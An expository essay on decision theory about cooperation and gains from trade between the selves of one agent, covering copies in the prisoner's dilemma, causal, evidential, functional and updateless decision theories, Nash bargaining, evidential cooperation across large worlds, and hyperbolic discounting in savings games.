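# Cooperation Between the Selves of One Agent, and Whether Gains From Trade Justify Dividing It

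## One agent as several deciders

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it wants and believes. It normally treats a person as one agent with one set of preferences and beliefs, but some problems are easier to describe if one person counts as several deciders. Economists have described people this way when studying temptation and self-control, as have philosophers when thinking about duplication, memory loss and quantum mechanics. Here, a *self* is any part of one agent that makes its own choice.

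Suppose someone who wants an early start sets an alarm for six, then switches it off and sleeps until eight. The morning self has undone the evening self's choice. Could the two have cooperated, given that the evening self is gone by morning and cannot reward, punish or argue with its successor? And did they have anything to trade? Perhaps both wanted the same thing and failed to act on it. Or perhaps they wanted different things, and some bargain would have left each better off by its own standards. If such bargains exist, are the gains a reason to treat one agent's decisions as the decisions of several parties?

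The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, noticed that a person who puts the alarm clock across the room is managing tomorrow's self much as one manages somebody else. He claimed only that people act as if two selves were alternately in command, and would not commit himself on whether there really are two. He distinguished this from ordinary changes of mood. A traveller who expects to want a film tonight makes sure the hotel room has a television. Another asks for a room without one because he expects the same desire, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. The first traveller has wants that compete for time and money, but only the second is in conflict with his evening self.

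The alarm clock case is harder to classify. Schelling observed that people tend to discount the sleeper's wishes because the sleeper seems to be the usual person with something missing, not yet awake enough to picture being late for work. If that is right, there is no second party to bargain with. But Schelling distrusted this easy verdict because he wrote about such cases only when awake, so the self that might prefer to stay in bed had no say.

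### Four ways of dividing an agent

The evening and morning selves are stages of one person. The earlier stage can affect the later one, for instance by moving the clock. The later stage can remember the earlier one but cannot affect it.

Copies of an agent can exist at the same time. Two runs of the same computer program are copies, and so would be a person and their atom-for-atom duplicate. Deterministic copies that start in the same state and receive the same information will make the same decisions, even if they cannot communicate.

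Branch counterparts come from the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that view, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the universe, and each branch contains a successor of the original observer. The successors share a past but diverge after the measurement, and their branches can have unequal weights in quantum theory.

Finally, an agent can be divided into the versions of it that would have seen different evidence. Someone who sees a coin land heads can ask what they would have done if they had seen tails. The version that sees tails may not exist, but what it would have chosen can still matter, because somebody may have predicted that choice and acted on the prediction.

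### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Copies make the simplest test of whether selves can cooperate with no contact between them. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or to defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider the game between two identical deterministic agents, each of whom knows that the other is identical. These are the payoffs, with the agent's own listed first:

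| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose effects are best. Its act doesn't affect what the copy does, so it assigns some probability *p* to the copy's cooperating and holds *p* fixed while it compares its two acts. Cooperating is worth 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is therefore better by 1, whatever *p* is. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1, when both would have got 2 by cooperating.

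In the formal version that Soares and Fallenstein describe, the agent draws a graph of causes and effects, cuts every link between its own act and that act's causes, and then traces what would follow from the act. This removes the link to the shared design that makes the two agents choose alike. The cut has a respectable motive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision aims to produce a good outcome rather than evidence of one.

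Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent instead chooses the act that would be the best news about how things are and will be. If it learned that it had cooperated, it would also learn that its copy had cooperated and that it was getting 2. Learning that it had defected would tell it that it was getting 1, so the agent cooperates.

EDT can favour cooperating even when the copy is imperfect. Let *q* be the probability that the two choices match. Under EDT, the expected payoff is 2*q* for cooperating and 3 − 2*q* for defecting, so cooperating is better whenever *q* is above three quarters. At 90 per cent, the payoffs are 1.8 and 1.2. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) showed that the general threshold is (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the ratio of what a player gains by defecting to what they gain from the other's cooperation. In his version,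 a player gains a thousand dollars by defecting and a million if the other cooperates, so the threshold is 0.5005. The two theories would therefore recommend different choices even if the replica matched the player only slightly more often than chance, and Lewis thought an ordinary fellow prisoner might well meet that threshold.

### Choosing for every copy at once

Several newer theories also recommend cooperation, but they do so by changing what the agent takes itself to be choosing. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an agent choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out, everywhere that computation runs. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present the successor to this theory, functional decision theory (FDT). They argue that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a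 fixed mathematical function and ask which output would bring about the best outcome. An agent facing a copy reasons that both of them are going through the same reasoning, so both will cooperate or both will defect. Mutual cooperation is better for the agent, so it cooperates.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two players to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if one displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too. It makes no sense to suppose that one gives a different answer to this sum while the other's answer stays fixed. They argue that CDT has the agent make just this kind of supposition.

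FDT differs from EDT in a case called the smoking lesion, where smoking does no harm but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. On the standard reading of EDT, which some of its defenders dispute, an agent who would enjoy smoking refrains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not compute the agent's decision, and so deciding differently would not change whether the agent has the lesion. FDT counts only correlations that arise from the decision procedure itself, such as the one between an agent and a copy that computes the same decision.

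Updateless decision theory (UDT) makes a difference once the selves have seen different things. Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which treats the agent as a program. The program looks for every place in the world where it runs on the same input, and picks the output with the best overall results. In doing so, it still considers the possibilities that its evidence has ruled out. In the theory's later form, the agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to each thing it might observe, and it follows the one that looked best before any evidence came in.

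An agent can do better by choosing a policy than by choosing each answer separately. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to an agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays only if the agent picks what it would have picked had the coin landed the other way. The heads and tails versions of the agent run the same program on different inputs, so their answers could differ. If each version expects the other to say $10, each does best by saying $10 too, so an agent that picks each answer separately can end up with only $10. An agent that picks a policy chooses $20 for both heads and tails and receives $20.

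These theories are incomplete. The copy's function has only one output for a given input. To weigh its options, the agent must suppose that the function had a different output, which is mathematically false, and there is no agreed method for working out what would follow. Wolfgang Schwarz presses this point in *On Functional Decision Theory*, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves leave the question open. What would follow seems obvious enough for an exact copy, but much less so for a self that resembles the agent only in part, as most of the selves in ordinary life do.

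### What "timeless" means

Lewis's main result was that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb's problems side by side. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take a visible thousand dollars or leave it, and a closed box contains a million if and only if a predictor expected the agent to leave the thousand. The agent faces the same decision if a fellow prisoner replaces the predictor. Lewis added that the prediction can come before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice does not affect it. Likewise, the two prisoners can choose in any order, as long as neither choice affects the other.

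Cooperation is timeless when it depends on the selves reasoning alike, with no message, payment or punishment passing between them. The selves may live at different times or at the same time. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* pairs this idea with the view that a decision determines an outcome but does not change it from one thing into another. An agent who cooperates with a copy does not alter what the copy was going to do. Moving the alarm clock across the room is not timeless cooperation, because one self is using physical means to influence another.

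### The causal reply

Lewis accepted the parallel with Newcomb's problem but drew the opposite conclusion. He held that it is rational to defect (he called it "ratting") no matter how alike the two players are or how sure they are of deciding alike. He argued that the other player will defect or not regardless of what I do, and in either case I am a thousand dollars better off if I defect. He granted that the copies always match, so repeating this does not answer his argument.

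Leslie (1991) thought the matching should count for more than this. He imagined a universe with two halves in which a person has an exact double. If the person throws a stone at a bird, so does the double. Leslie called this relation "quasi-causing" and conceded that it is not real causation, but argued that it guarantees just as well that things get done. When asking what would happen if the agent acted otherwise, Lewis holds the double's act fixed, while Leslie lets it vary with the agent's because the two cannot differ.

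Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which an agent's earlier and later selves choose differently although its preferences have not changed. A CDT agent knows that someone is about to copy it and make it play against the copy. Before the copying, it would choose to rewrite itself to cooperate, because this would cause both players to cooperate and raise its payoff from 1 to 2. If it misses that chance and gets another just after the copying, it declines, because rewriting itself would no longer affect the other player. Yudkowsky and Soares, discussing Newcomb's problem, report a reply that defenders of CDT make to this sort of argument. The defenders say that some situations reward irrationality, and that doing badly in them is no criticism of a rational agent. This reply is consistent, but anyone who gives it must accept that copies who follow CDT, and have made no arrangements in advance,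 cannot cooperate timelessly in this game.

### Cooperation, coordination and trade

Selves cooperate when each does its part in a pattern of action that serves them better than acting separately would. This definition covers two rather different situations.

In one, the selves all want the same thing but may fail to act on one plan. The $20 policy is an example. *Agents can get stuck in self distrusting equilibria* gives a more familiar one, about a man called Dean who wants to get his work done. Going to bed early would help, but he doubts that tomorrow's self will work hard even when rested, so he stays up. Tomorrow's self has the same doubt about the next day's self. Each self does what is best given what it expects of the others, and the work suffers. A plan that every self trusted would fix this. The gain would come from coordination, since no self would have to give up anything it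 valued in exchange.

Selves can trade only if they judge the outcome by different standards. Suppose tonight's self wants to watch a late film but cares more about an early start, while tomorrow's self cares only about sleep. Tonight's self could skip the film and go to bed two hours earlier, and in return tomorrow's self would get up an hour before it wished to. Each gives something up but, by its own standard, does better than under the default, which is the outcome if they make no deal. The deal is hard to enforce, because by six o'clock tomorrow's self already has its extra sleep and can still switch off the alarm. If the selves all work towards one goal, giving each task to the self best able to do it is a division of labour rather than trade, and a single planner would arrange things the same way. This is the case in *On Defecting On Yourself*, which applies the economist David Ricardo's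 theory of comparative advantage to the time-slices of one person, who are good at different tasks.

The copies in the prisoner's dilemma are identical, but their interests conflict because each wants the payoff for itself. If both cared only about the total payoff, the dilemma would disappear. The total is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so each copy raises it by cooperating whatever the other does, and even a CDT agent would cooperate.

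## When selves have anything to trade

Copies who care only about the total payoff have no use for a deal. Whether other selves do depends on what each of them wants, which outcomes they could jointly bring about, and what happens by default. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the utility functions of two selves and *d* the default. The two have a gain from trade if *u*₁ and *u*₂ represent different preferences and some feasible outcome *x* is better than *d* for both, so that *u*₁(*x*) > *u*₁(*d*) and *u*₂(*x*) > *u*₂(*d*).

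The standard treatment goes back to Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which illustrates it with two people, Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. If they reach no agreement, each keeps what he owns.

| Good | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
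| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat in return for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gives up 8 units of utility and receives 20, while Jack gives up 4 and receives 9, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. These gains are not on a common scale, since multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten would describe the same preferences. The test still applies because it requires only that each man gain by his own measure.

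### Selves with a single standard

Now suppose the parties are selves who share one utility function, *u*, and the same beliefs. If some feasible *x* is better than *d* for either of them, it is better for both, because *u*(*x*) > *u*(*d*). Then *d* was a mistake by a standard they both accept, and moving from *d* to *x* is a coordination gain.

A single planner could have achieved the same gain. However the selves choose, the result is some combination of acts, one for each self. A planner who chooses the whole policy can pick any of those combinations, so the planner's best choice is at least as good as anything the selves reach separately. The comparison is fair only if the planner has the same options and information as the selves. Planning may also take effort, which can make it better to leave some choices to the self who faces them, but a planner can take that effort into account too.

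The best joint plan also needs no enforcement, because if one self could raise the shared payoff by departing from the plan, it wouldn't be the best one. The best plan is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no party gains by departing alone. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, credit this point to the economists Marschak and Radner.

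Worse plans can also be equilibria. Emmons and colleagues describe two identical taxis in a town where one group needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The shared payoff is 2 if the taxis make different trips and 1 if they make the same trip. If each taxi chooses its trip by tossing a fair coin, the expected payoff is 1.5, and neither can improve on this alone, because whichever trip it makes, the other has an even chance of duplicating it. *Multiagent Value Iteration Algorithms in Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares this sort of problem to a search that adjusts one variable at a time. A walker who may step only north, south, east or west can get stuck in the same way on a sharp ridge that climbs to the north-east.

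Selves that reason alike can sometimes escape the trap. In another version of the game, both groups are large and need both taxis, so the payoff is 1 if the taxis go together and 0 otherwise. Tossing coins is again an equilibrium, now worth 0.5. A self that follows CDT and expects the other to toss has no reason to do anything else. A self that treats its choice as also settling its copy's choice will compare both tossing with both driving home, choose to drive home, and get 1.

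In the original game, being alike is a disadvantage, because copies with nothing to tell them apart must use the same strategy. The best they can do is toss coins, which gets them 1.5 on average. Aiming for the asymmetric plan can even leave copies worse off. Emmons and colleagues imagine ten robots who get 1 if all of them choose *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* while the other nine choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. The robots' best chance of achieving the second outcome is for each to pick *b* with probability one tenth and *c* otherwise. Even then, exactly one picks *b* only about 39 per cent of the time, so they do better if they all choose *a*.

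### Two versions of updateless decision theory

The taxis' difficulty disappears if somebody paints a 1 on one of them and a 2 on the other. Both can then follow the policy "1 goes home, 2 goes to work", and the payoff is 2. But an agent can find this solution only if it chooses policies, and the first version of UDT chose only acts.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the two versions side by side. UDT 1.0 receives an input *X* and gives each possible output *Y* the score

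EU(*Y*) = Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) · *U*(*E*),

where the sum runs over the possible histories *E* of the world, *U*(*E*) is the utility of a history, and *M* is the probability of that history if the program were to return *Y* on input *X*. It then returns the output with the highest score. UDT 1.1 instead scores each complete mapping *f* from inputs to outputs:

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) · *U*(*E*).

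It finds the best mapping before considering the input, and then returns whatever that mapping assigns to the input.

In the coin game, an agent asks for $10 or $20 and gets nothing if its counterfactual twin would have asked for a different sum. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent sees heads, gives probability *r* to the twin's asking for $20, and treats that answer as independent of its own because the twin has a different input. Its expected payoff is 10(1 − *r*) dollars if it asks for $10 and 20*r* dollars if it asks for $20, so it asks for $10 whenever *r* is below one third. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four mappings from coin results to requests. "Always $10" is worth $10, "always $20" is worth $20, and the two mixed mappings are worth nothing, so it asks for $20.

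McAllister notes that Dai left open how the function *M* arrives at its probabilities. If *M* treated the twins' answers as closely linked, a UDT 1.0 agent would also ask for $20. A UDT 1.1 agent asks for $20 without relying on that link. In either case, the extra $10 is a coordination gain.

### Comparative advantage between hours

Stages of a person who are good at different things seem to have more to offer each other. The advice in the essay *On Defecting On Yourself* is to rest when worn down and do research when alert. Suppose that a writer has one alert hour and one tired hour:

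| | Pages, if spent writing | Units of rest, if spent resting |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert hour** | 4 | 1 |
| **Tired hour** | 1 | 2 |

Splitting each hour evenly between writing and rest gives the writer 2.5 pages and 1.5 units of rest. Writing for the whole alert hour and resting for the whole tired one gives more of both, with 4 pages and 2 units of rest. This is because the writer gives up four pages for each unit of rest in the alert hour, but only half a page in the tired one.

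The advice is sound, but it doesn't require trade between selves, because a single planner who valued a unit of rest at between half a page and four pages would draw up the same timetable. Below half a page, the planner would write in both hours, and above four pages, the planner would rest in both. A commenter on the essay prefers to think of a person as one entity extended in time, with tomorrow's self as much a part of it as a right hand. Selves who specialise in different universes aren't trading either, if they have a common goal.

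With the same table, selves that value different things can gain from trade, depending on which self values what. Suppose the alert self cares only about how much rest the day contains, and the tired self only about how many pages get written. By default the alert self rests badly and the tired self writes slowly, for a total of 1 unit of rest and 1 page. If they swap tasks, each does the job it doesn't care about, but the day then contains 2 units of rest and 4 pages, so both are better off.

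If the preferences are reversed, so that the alert self wants pages and the tired self wants rest, the selves have nothing to trade. Each does by default what it likes and does well. The day yields 4 pages and 2 units of rest, and more of either would mean less of the other. So a difference in values is not enough for trade. There must also be an alternative to the default that both selves prefer.

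### Caring about one's own share

Selves with exactly the same character can still have different standards, as the selfish copies in the prisoner's dilemma do. Two copies who each say "I want the cake" have the same taste but different utility functions, because each copy's utility rises with its own share.

Selfishness alone doesn't guarantee a trade either. If Jack had valued every good just as Bill did, any exchange that gained Bill 12 would have left Jack 12 worse off. It helps if each extra portion of a good is worth less than the one before. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, describe two people, Alice and Bob, for each of whom half a cake is worth 20 and a whole cake 30. If they would otherwise toss a coin for the whole cake, each expects 15, whereas splitting it in half gives each 20.

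### Different beliefs

Critch and Russell use the cake mainly to show that parties can also trade on a disagreement about the facts. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. They could tell an agent to cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each of them, or to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the second option, so both prefer it.

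This gain exists only so long as Alice and Bob each judge the bet by their own beliefs. Under any single probability *p* that the cake is red, their expected payoffs from the bet are 30*p* for Alice and 30(1 − *p*) for Bob. These total 30, while sharing would have given them 40, so at least one of them must do worse than by sharing, whichever probability is right. Critch and Russell assume that the two know each other's opinions and still disagree. Selves of one agent will often differ only because they have seen different things, and if they could pool what they know, this reason for trading might well disappear.

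Selves who want the same thing can still gain from trade if their beliefs differ. Suppose a morning self decides what to eat and an evening self decides when to sleep, and both want only the person's health. Each thinks that changing its own habit would do 1 unit of harm and that changing the other's would do 5 units of good, so each expects a net gain of 4 units if both change. This is why the shared-utility argument had to assume shared beliefs as well. A planner who averaged the two opinions would also make both changes, because each change would do 2 units of good on the averaged estimate.

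### Treutlein's no-trade result

The most developed model of trade without contact is in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023). Its parties are strangers scattered across a universe so large that they can't affect one another, though some of them reason alike. Each cares about what happens everywhere and takes its own willingness to compromise as evidence that the others will compromise too.

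In one of Treutlein's examples, a second Alice and Bob have 10 and 5 units of a resource. Alice's utility is the total amount that the two of them spend on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns in each place separately, with *x* units spent on them in one place worth √(2*x*) to him. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. If each instead devotes about 1.85 units to Bob's goals and the rest to Alice's, Alice gets 11.3 and Bob 3.85. Both gain because the last unit Bob would have spent on his goals at his own end adds little to his utility, while the first unit spent on them at Alice's end adds much more. In general, both parties can gain from a deal whenever one's utility can be exchanged for the other's at different rates in different places.

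In the full model, the parties don't know whom they are dealing with. Each has a *type*, which covers its values and its circumstances. Write *p*(*t*′ | *t*) for the probability that a party of type *t* gives to any other party's being of type *t*′. With a great many parties, what one party does for itself hardly matters, and a compromise benefits type *t* when

Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) · *G*(*t*′) > *p*(*t* | *t*) · *L*.

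The sum runs over the types other than *t*. *G*(*t*′) is what *t* gains when a party of type *t*′ compromises, and *L* is what *t* loses, by its own standard, when a party of its own type compromises. If everyone is certain that all the others share their type, *p*(*t* | *t*) is 1 and every other probability is 0, so the left side is 0. *L* can't be negative, because each party was already doing what was best by its own values, so no trade is possible.

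Short of certainty, the gains depend on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein works out a case with two equally common types, first where utility is the square root of the resources spent and then where it is their logarithm. These are the gains over the default, with a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case:

| Probability that another party shares one's type | Gain, square root | Gain, logarithm |
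|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 5% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent's selves are usually much more alike than strangers are, which puts them near the bottom of the table. But the result does not cover the copies in the prisoner's dilemma, because Treutlein assumes that a party's payoff from an act depends only on the types involved, not on which party performs it. In the dilemma, cooperating gives 2 to the other copy and nothing to the one that cooperates, so each copy's payoff depends on which of them cooperates.

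### Choosing among deals

When there are gains to be had, there is usually more than one way of dividing them. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains,

(*u*₁(*x*) − *u*₁(*d*)) · (*u*₂(*x*) − *u*₂(*d*)),

among outcomes that leave neither below the default. Bill and Jack's deal has a product of 12 × 5 = 60. If Bill kept the ball, their gains would be 14 and 4 and the product 56. Changing the scale of either party's utility multiplies every product by the same number, so it makes no difference to the choice.

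Nash derived the formula from a few conditions. The parties do not settle on an outcome if another is better for both. If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. If they would agree on an outcome from a range of options, they still agree on it when some of the other options are removed. Such a formula is also useful to selves who can't communicate, because they need to settle on the same deal independently. Treutlein argues that similar reasoners might each arrive at a simple rule that has plausible conditions behind it. Others apply the same formula to bargaining between moral views.

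How good the solution is depends on the default. In one of Treutlein's games, each of two players gets 3 if both look after themselves. The second player also has an act that would make the first lose 6 and itself lose only 1. If the threat of that act sets the default, the Nash solution gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75. This counts as a gain for the first player relative to the default, but leaves it worse off than if both had looked after themselves. Treutlein doubts that threats matter much between parties who can't make any explicitly, but regards the right choice of default as an open question.

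### Every efficient deal maximises a weighted sum

An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no feasible change would make one party better off without making another worse off. The Nash solution is Pareto-optimal. If the feasible outcomes form a convex set, every Pareto-optimal deal maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂, with nonnegative weights that are not both zero.

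Convexity means that if two points are feasible, so is every point on the straight line between them. Lotteries make this possible, since an even chance of two outcomes gives each party an expected utility halfway between the two. Without lotteries the theorem can fail. Suppose the only options are worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) to the two parties. All three are Pareto-optimal, but (1, 1) never has the highest weighted sum, because whatever the weights, one of the other two scores at least 1.5 times as much. If the parties can toss a coin between those two, each can expect 1.5, and (1, 1) is no longer Pareto-optimal.

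*Proof of fungibility theorem* contains a short geometric argument for the general case. On a graph with one party's utility on each axis, the feasible utilities form a convex region. A Pareto-optimal point lies on the edge of this region, so one can draw a straight line through it that leaves the whole region on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights.

For the Nash solution, the weights come out of Nash's own proof. Measure gains from the default, and rescale them so that the solution is the point (1, 1). Now suppose some feasible point (1 + *a*, 1 + *b*) had a larger sum, so that *a* + *b* is positive. A lottery that gave this point with a small probability *t*, and the solution otherwise, would have the product

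(1 + *ta*)(1 + *tb*) = 1 + *t*(*a* + *b*) + *t*²*ab*,

which is more than 1 when *t* is small enough. But (1, 1) was supposed to have the largest product, so no such point exists, and the solution also maximises the sum of the rescaled gains. In the original units, each party's weight is one divided by its gain.

Bill's weight is therefore 1/12 and Jack's 1/5. The ball is worth 2/12 to Bill and 1/5 to Jack, so it goes to Jack. The box is worth 4/12 to Bill and 1/5 to Jack, so Bill keeps it. Giving each good in the table to the man with the higher weighted value would reproduce the whole deal without any bargaining. The same is true of the alert self who wants rest and the tired self who wants pages. They gain 1 unit of rest and 3 pages by swapping, which is also their Nash solution, and a planner who valued a unit of rest at three pages would choose the same timetable for them. Nobody could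 tell from the timetable alone whether two selves had struck a bargain or one agent had wanted both rest and pages.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that every party would accept the outcome that maximises a given weighted sum. In another of Treutlein's games, one player can depart from the default, losing 1 so that the other gains 3. This raises the equally weighted sum of their utilities, and also the sum after the two utility functions are rescaled to have the same variance, but the first player would refuse it. Parties can also miss possible gains if each chooses its own weights. Treutlein proves that this happens when they maximise differently weighted sums, can shift their efforts smoothly between goals, and each contribute separately to the result.

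When the parties hold different beliefs, the weights that describe a deal at the outset may not describe how to carry it out. Critch and Russell prove that no agent can implement the cake bet by waiting to see the colour and then maximising a sum with fixed weights. If the agent gives Alice weight *r* and Bob 1 − *r*, handing Alice the cake scores 30*r*, handing it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and sharing it scores 20 whatever *r* is. No value of *r* makes it best to give everything to Alice when the cake is red and everything to Bob when it is green. To honour the bet, the agent must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the agent has seen. If they started with equal weights, a red cake makes Alice's weight nine times Bob's. An agent that served two of its own selves this way would seem to change its priorities whenever one predicted better than the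 other, even though it was keeping to a single agreement.

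## Present and future selves with different preferences

Bill and Jack could both gain from trade because they valued the same goods differently. A person's present and future selves may disagree even if they share every taste and belief, because each gives extra weight to its own present. Economists describe this with a *discount function*, *D*(*k*), the weight a person puts on a benefit *k* periods away, with *D*(0) = 1.

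### Three ways of discounting

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Internal Conflict & Hyperbolic Discounting* sets out three such functions:

| Discounting | Weight on a benefit *k* periods away |
|---|---|
| Exponential | δᵏ |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + *ak*) |
| Quasi-hyperbolic (beta-delta) | 1 if *k* = 0, and βδᵏ if *k* is 1 or more |

Here *a* is positive, and β and δ are normally between 0 and 1. In the quasi-hyperbolic form, β lowers the weight of all later outcomes relative to immediate ones. Setting β to 1 gives exponential discounting.

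Whitman (2006), in *Against the New Paternalism*, notes that many people would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, yet would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Someone who discounts exponentially, and values money in proportion to its amount, can't have both preferences. If their daily discount factor δ is above 10/11, they will wait a day for the extra $10, however far off the choice is. A hyperbolic discounter with *a* = 0.2 per day values tomorrow's $110 at 91.7, so takes the $100 today. When the same choice is 100 days away, they value the $110 at 5.19 and the $100 at 4.76, so they prefer the $110. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 has the same effect, since the $110 is worth 55 in both cases, while the $100 is worth 100 today but only 50 from a distance.

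The pattern does not prove that anyone is inconsistent, because a person might be short of cash today and expect not to be in 100 days. The stages disagree only if the person who chose the later $110 switches to the $100 when the day arrives.

They can disagree about a whole plan in the same way. Suppose someone has β = 1/2 and δ = 0.9 a year, gets utility equal to the logarithm of each year's spending, and will retire on a fixed sum that earns no interest. Before retiring, this person plans to spend 10 per cent of the remaining money each year of retirement. On retiring, the person prefers to spend 18 per cent in the first year and 10 per cent of the remainder every year after that. A year later, the person again prefers to spend 18 per cent of what is left that year and 10 per cent a year afterwards.

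### From broken plans to a game

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will keep to it. If discounting depends only on how far away a benefit is, the person will keep to the plan only if discounting is exponential. Suppose *D*(*t*) is the weight given to a benefit *t* years away. In 1956, how the person divides consumption between 1957 and 1958 depends on the ratio *D*(2)/*D*(1). In 1957, it depends on *D*(1)/*D*(0). Plans made at every date will agree only if each further year of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion.

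Strotz thought people who notice their own inconsistency have two strategies. They can *precommit*, by closing off later options or arranging a penalty for using them. Strotz himself took his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by being paid sooner. Alternatively, they can plan consistently, by choosing the best of the plans they will actually follow.

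Strotz concluded that the person over time is "an infinity of individuals" and compared them to brothers living off an estate. Each brother cares about all of them, but not equally. The oldest decides how to divide the income, and every year the oldest dies. While he is in charge, he can put the estate in an irrevocable trust, or he can give his favourites extra now, knowing that they will be out of favour later. Strotz could not see whose wishes ought to prevail, because deciding that would mean comparing the welfare of different individuals.

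Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, studied a similar succession, with generations in place of brothers. Each generation chooses its own saving and gives beta-delta weights to later generations. Laibson (1996) reports in *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy* that they found every generation would be better off if all of them saved slightly more than they do in equilibrium.

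Laibson replaced the generations with the selves of one person. Each self inherits some wealth, consumes part of it and leaves the rest, with interest, to the next. If life has a known last period, the game can have only one solution, which can be found by working backwards. The last self consumes everything, the self before it takes this into account when deciding how much to leave, and so on back to the first.

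Laibson calculates that the selves save 13.3 per cent of their income in equilibrium when β = 0.6, δ = 0.99, the interest rate is 4 per cent and the horizon is long. If the first self could fix one savings rate for itself and all its successors, it would choose 24.1 per cent, and every self would be better off. The first self gains because it could have chosen the equilibrium rate but prefers the higher one. Each later self prefers the higher rate for the same reason, and also inherits more.

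Diamond and Koszegi (2000), in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting and Retirement*, argue that saving is low because today's self expects tomorrow's self to overspend, and so leaves it less money. If today's self could make tomorrow's self save more, it would leave more, and both would gain.

The gap of about 11 percentage points is close to one the economist Douglas Bernheim found in a survey, in which American baby boomers reported saving about ten points less of their income than they thought they should. Laibson chose β = 0.6 to produce a gap of roughly this size, so the match is not separate evidence that people's selves play this game. He notes that the value does fit experiments on how people discount over a year.

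### A task that each self leaves to the others

Selves can all prefer a plan that none of them will carry out. Suppose that on each of several days, a person can do a task that costs 6 that day and brings a reward of 8 the next, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. Each self counts the cost of its own task in full and the reward at half, so the task is worth −6 + 4 = −2 and the self skips it. But each self halves both the cost and the reward of a later self's task, which makes that task worth −3 + 4 = +1, so it wants all the later selves to do theirs.

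The default is that everyone skips. If there are *n* selves and all of them do the task, the first loses 2 on its own task and gains 1 from each of the other *n* − 1, for a total of *n* − 3. With three selves it breaks even, and with four it comes out ahead by 1. The later selves gain more, because each also collects the reward for the task done the day before:

| | Reward from the day before | Own task | Later tasks | Total gain |
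|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self 1** | 0 | −2 | +3 | 1 |
| **Self 2** | 8 | −2 | +2 | 8 |
| **Self 3** | 8 | −2 | +1 | 7 |
| **Self 4** | 8 | −2 | 0 | 6 |

These figures exclude past costs and rewards. If each self counted those in full, the gains would be 1, 2, 3 and 4, and all four selves would still prefer the plan. Since the selves judge by different standards, the improvement is a gain from trade.

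However, the plan fails, starting with the last self. Self 4 skips its task because skipping is better for it and no later self can respond. Self 3 knows that self 4 will skip whatever happens, so it would get nothing in return for doing its own task, and it skips too. By the same reasoning, self 2 skips, and then self 1.

A conditional plan, in which each self does the task only if all the earlier ones did, also fails. Even if self 4 would follow the plan, self 3 would be giving up 2 to gain 1.

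The unravelling depends on the selves knowing which task is last. Suppose that after each task there is a 90 per cent chance of another the next day, so that on average nine more will follow. A self that expects one lapse to end the conditional plan then weighs a loss of 2 against an expected gain of 9, and does the task. Everyone skipping is still an equilibrium, because a self that expects the rest to skip has no reason to do its own task. MIT OpenCourseWare makes the same point about saving problems, which have one solution when there is a deadline but can have many when there is none.

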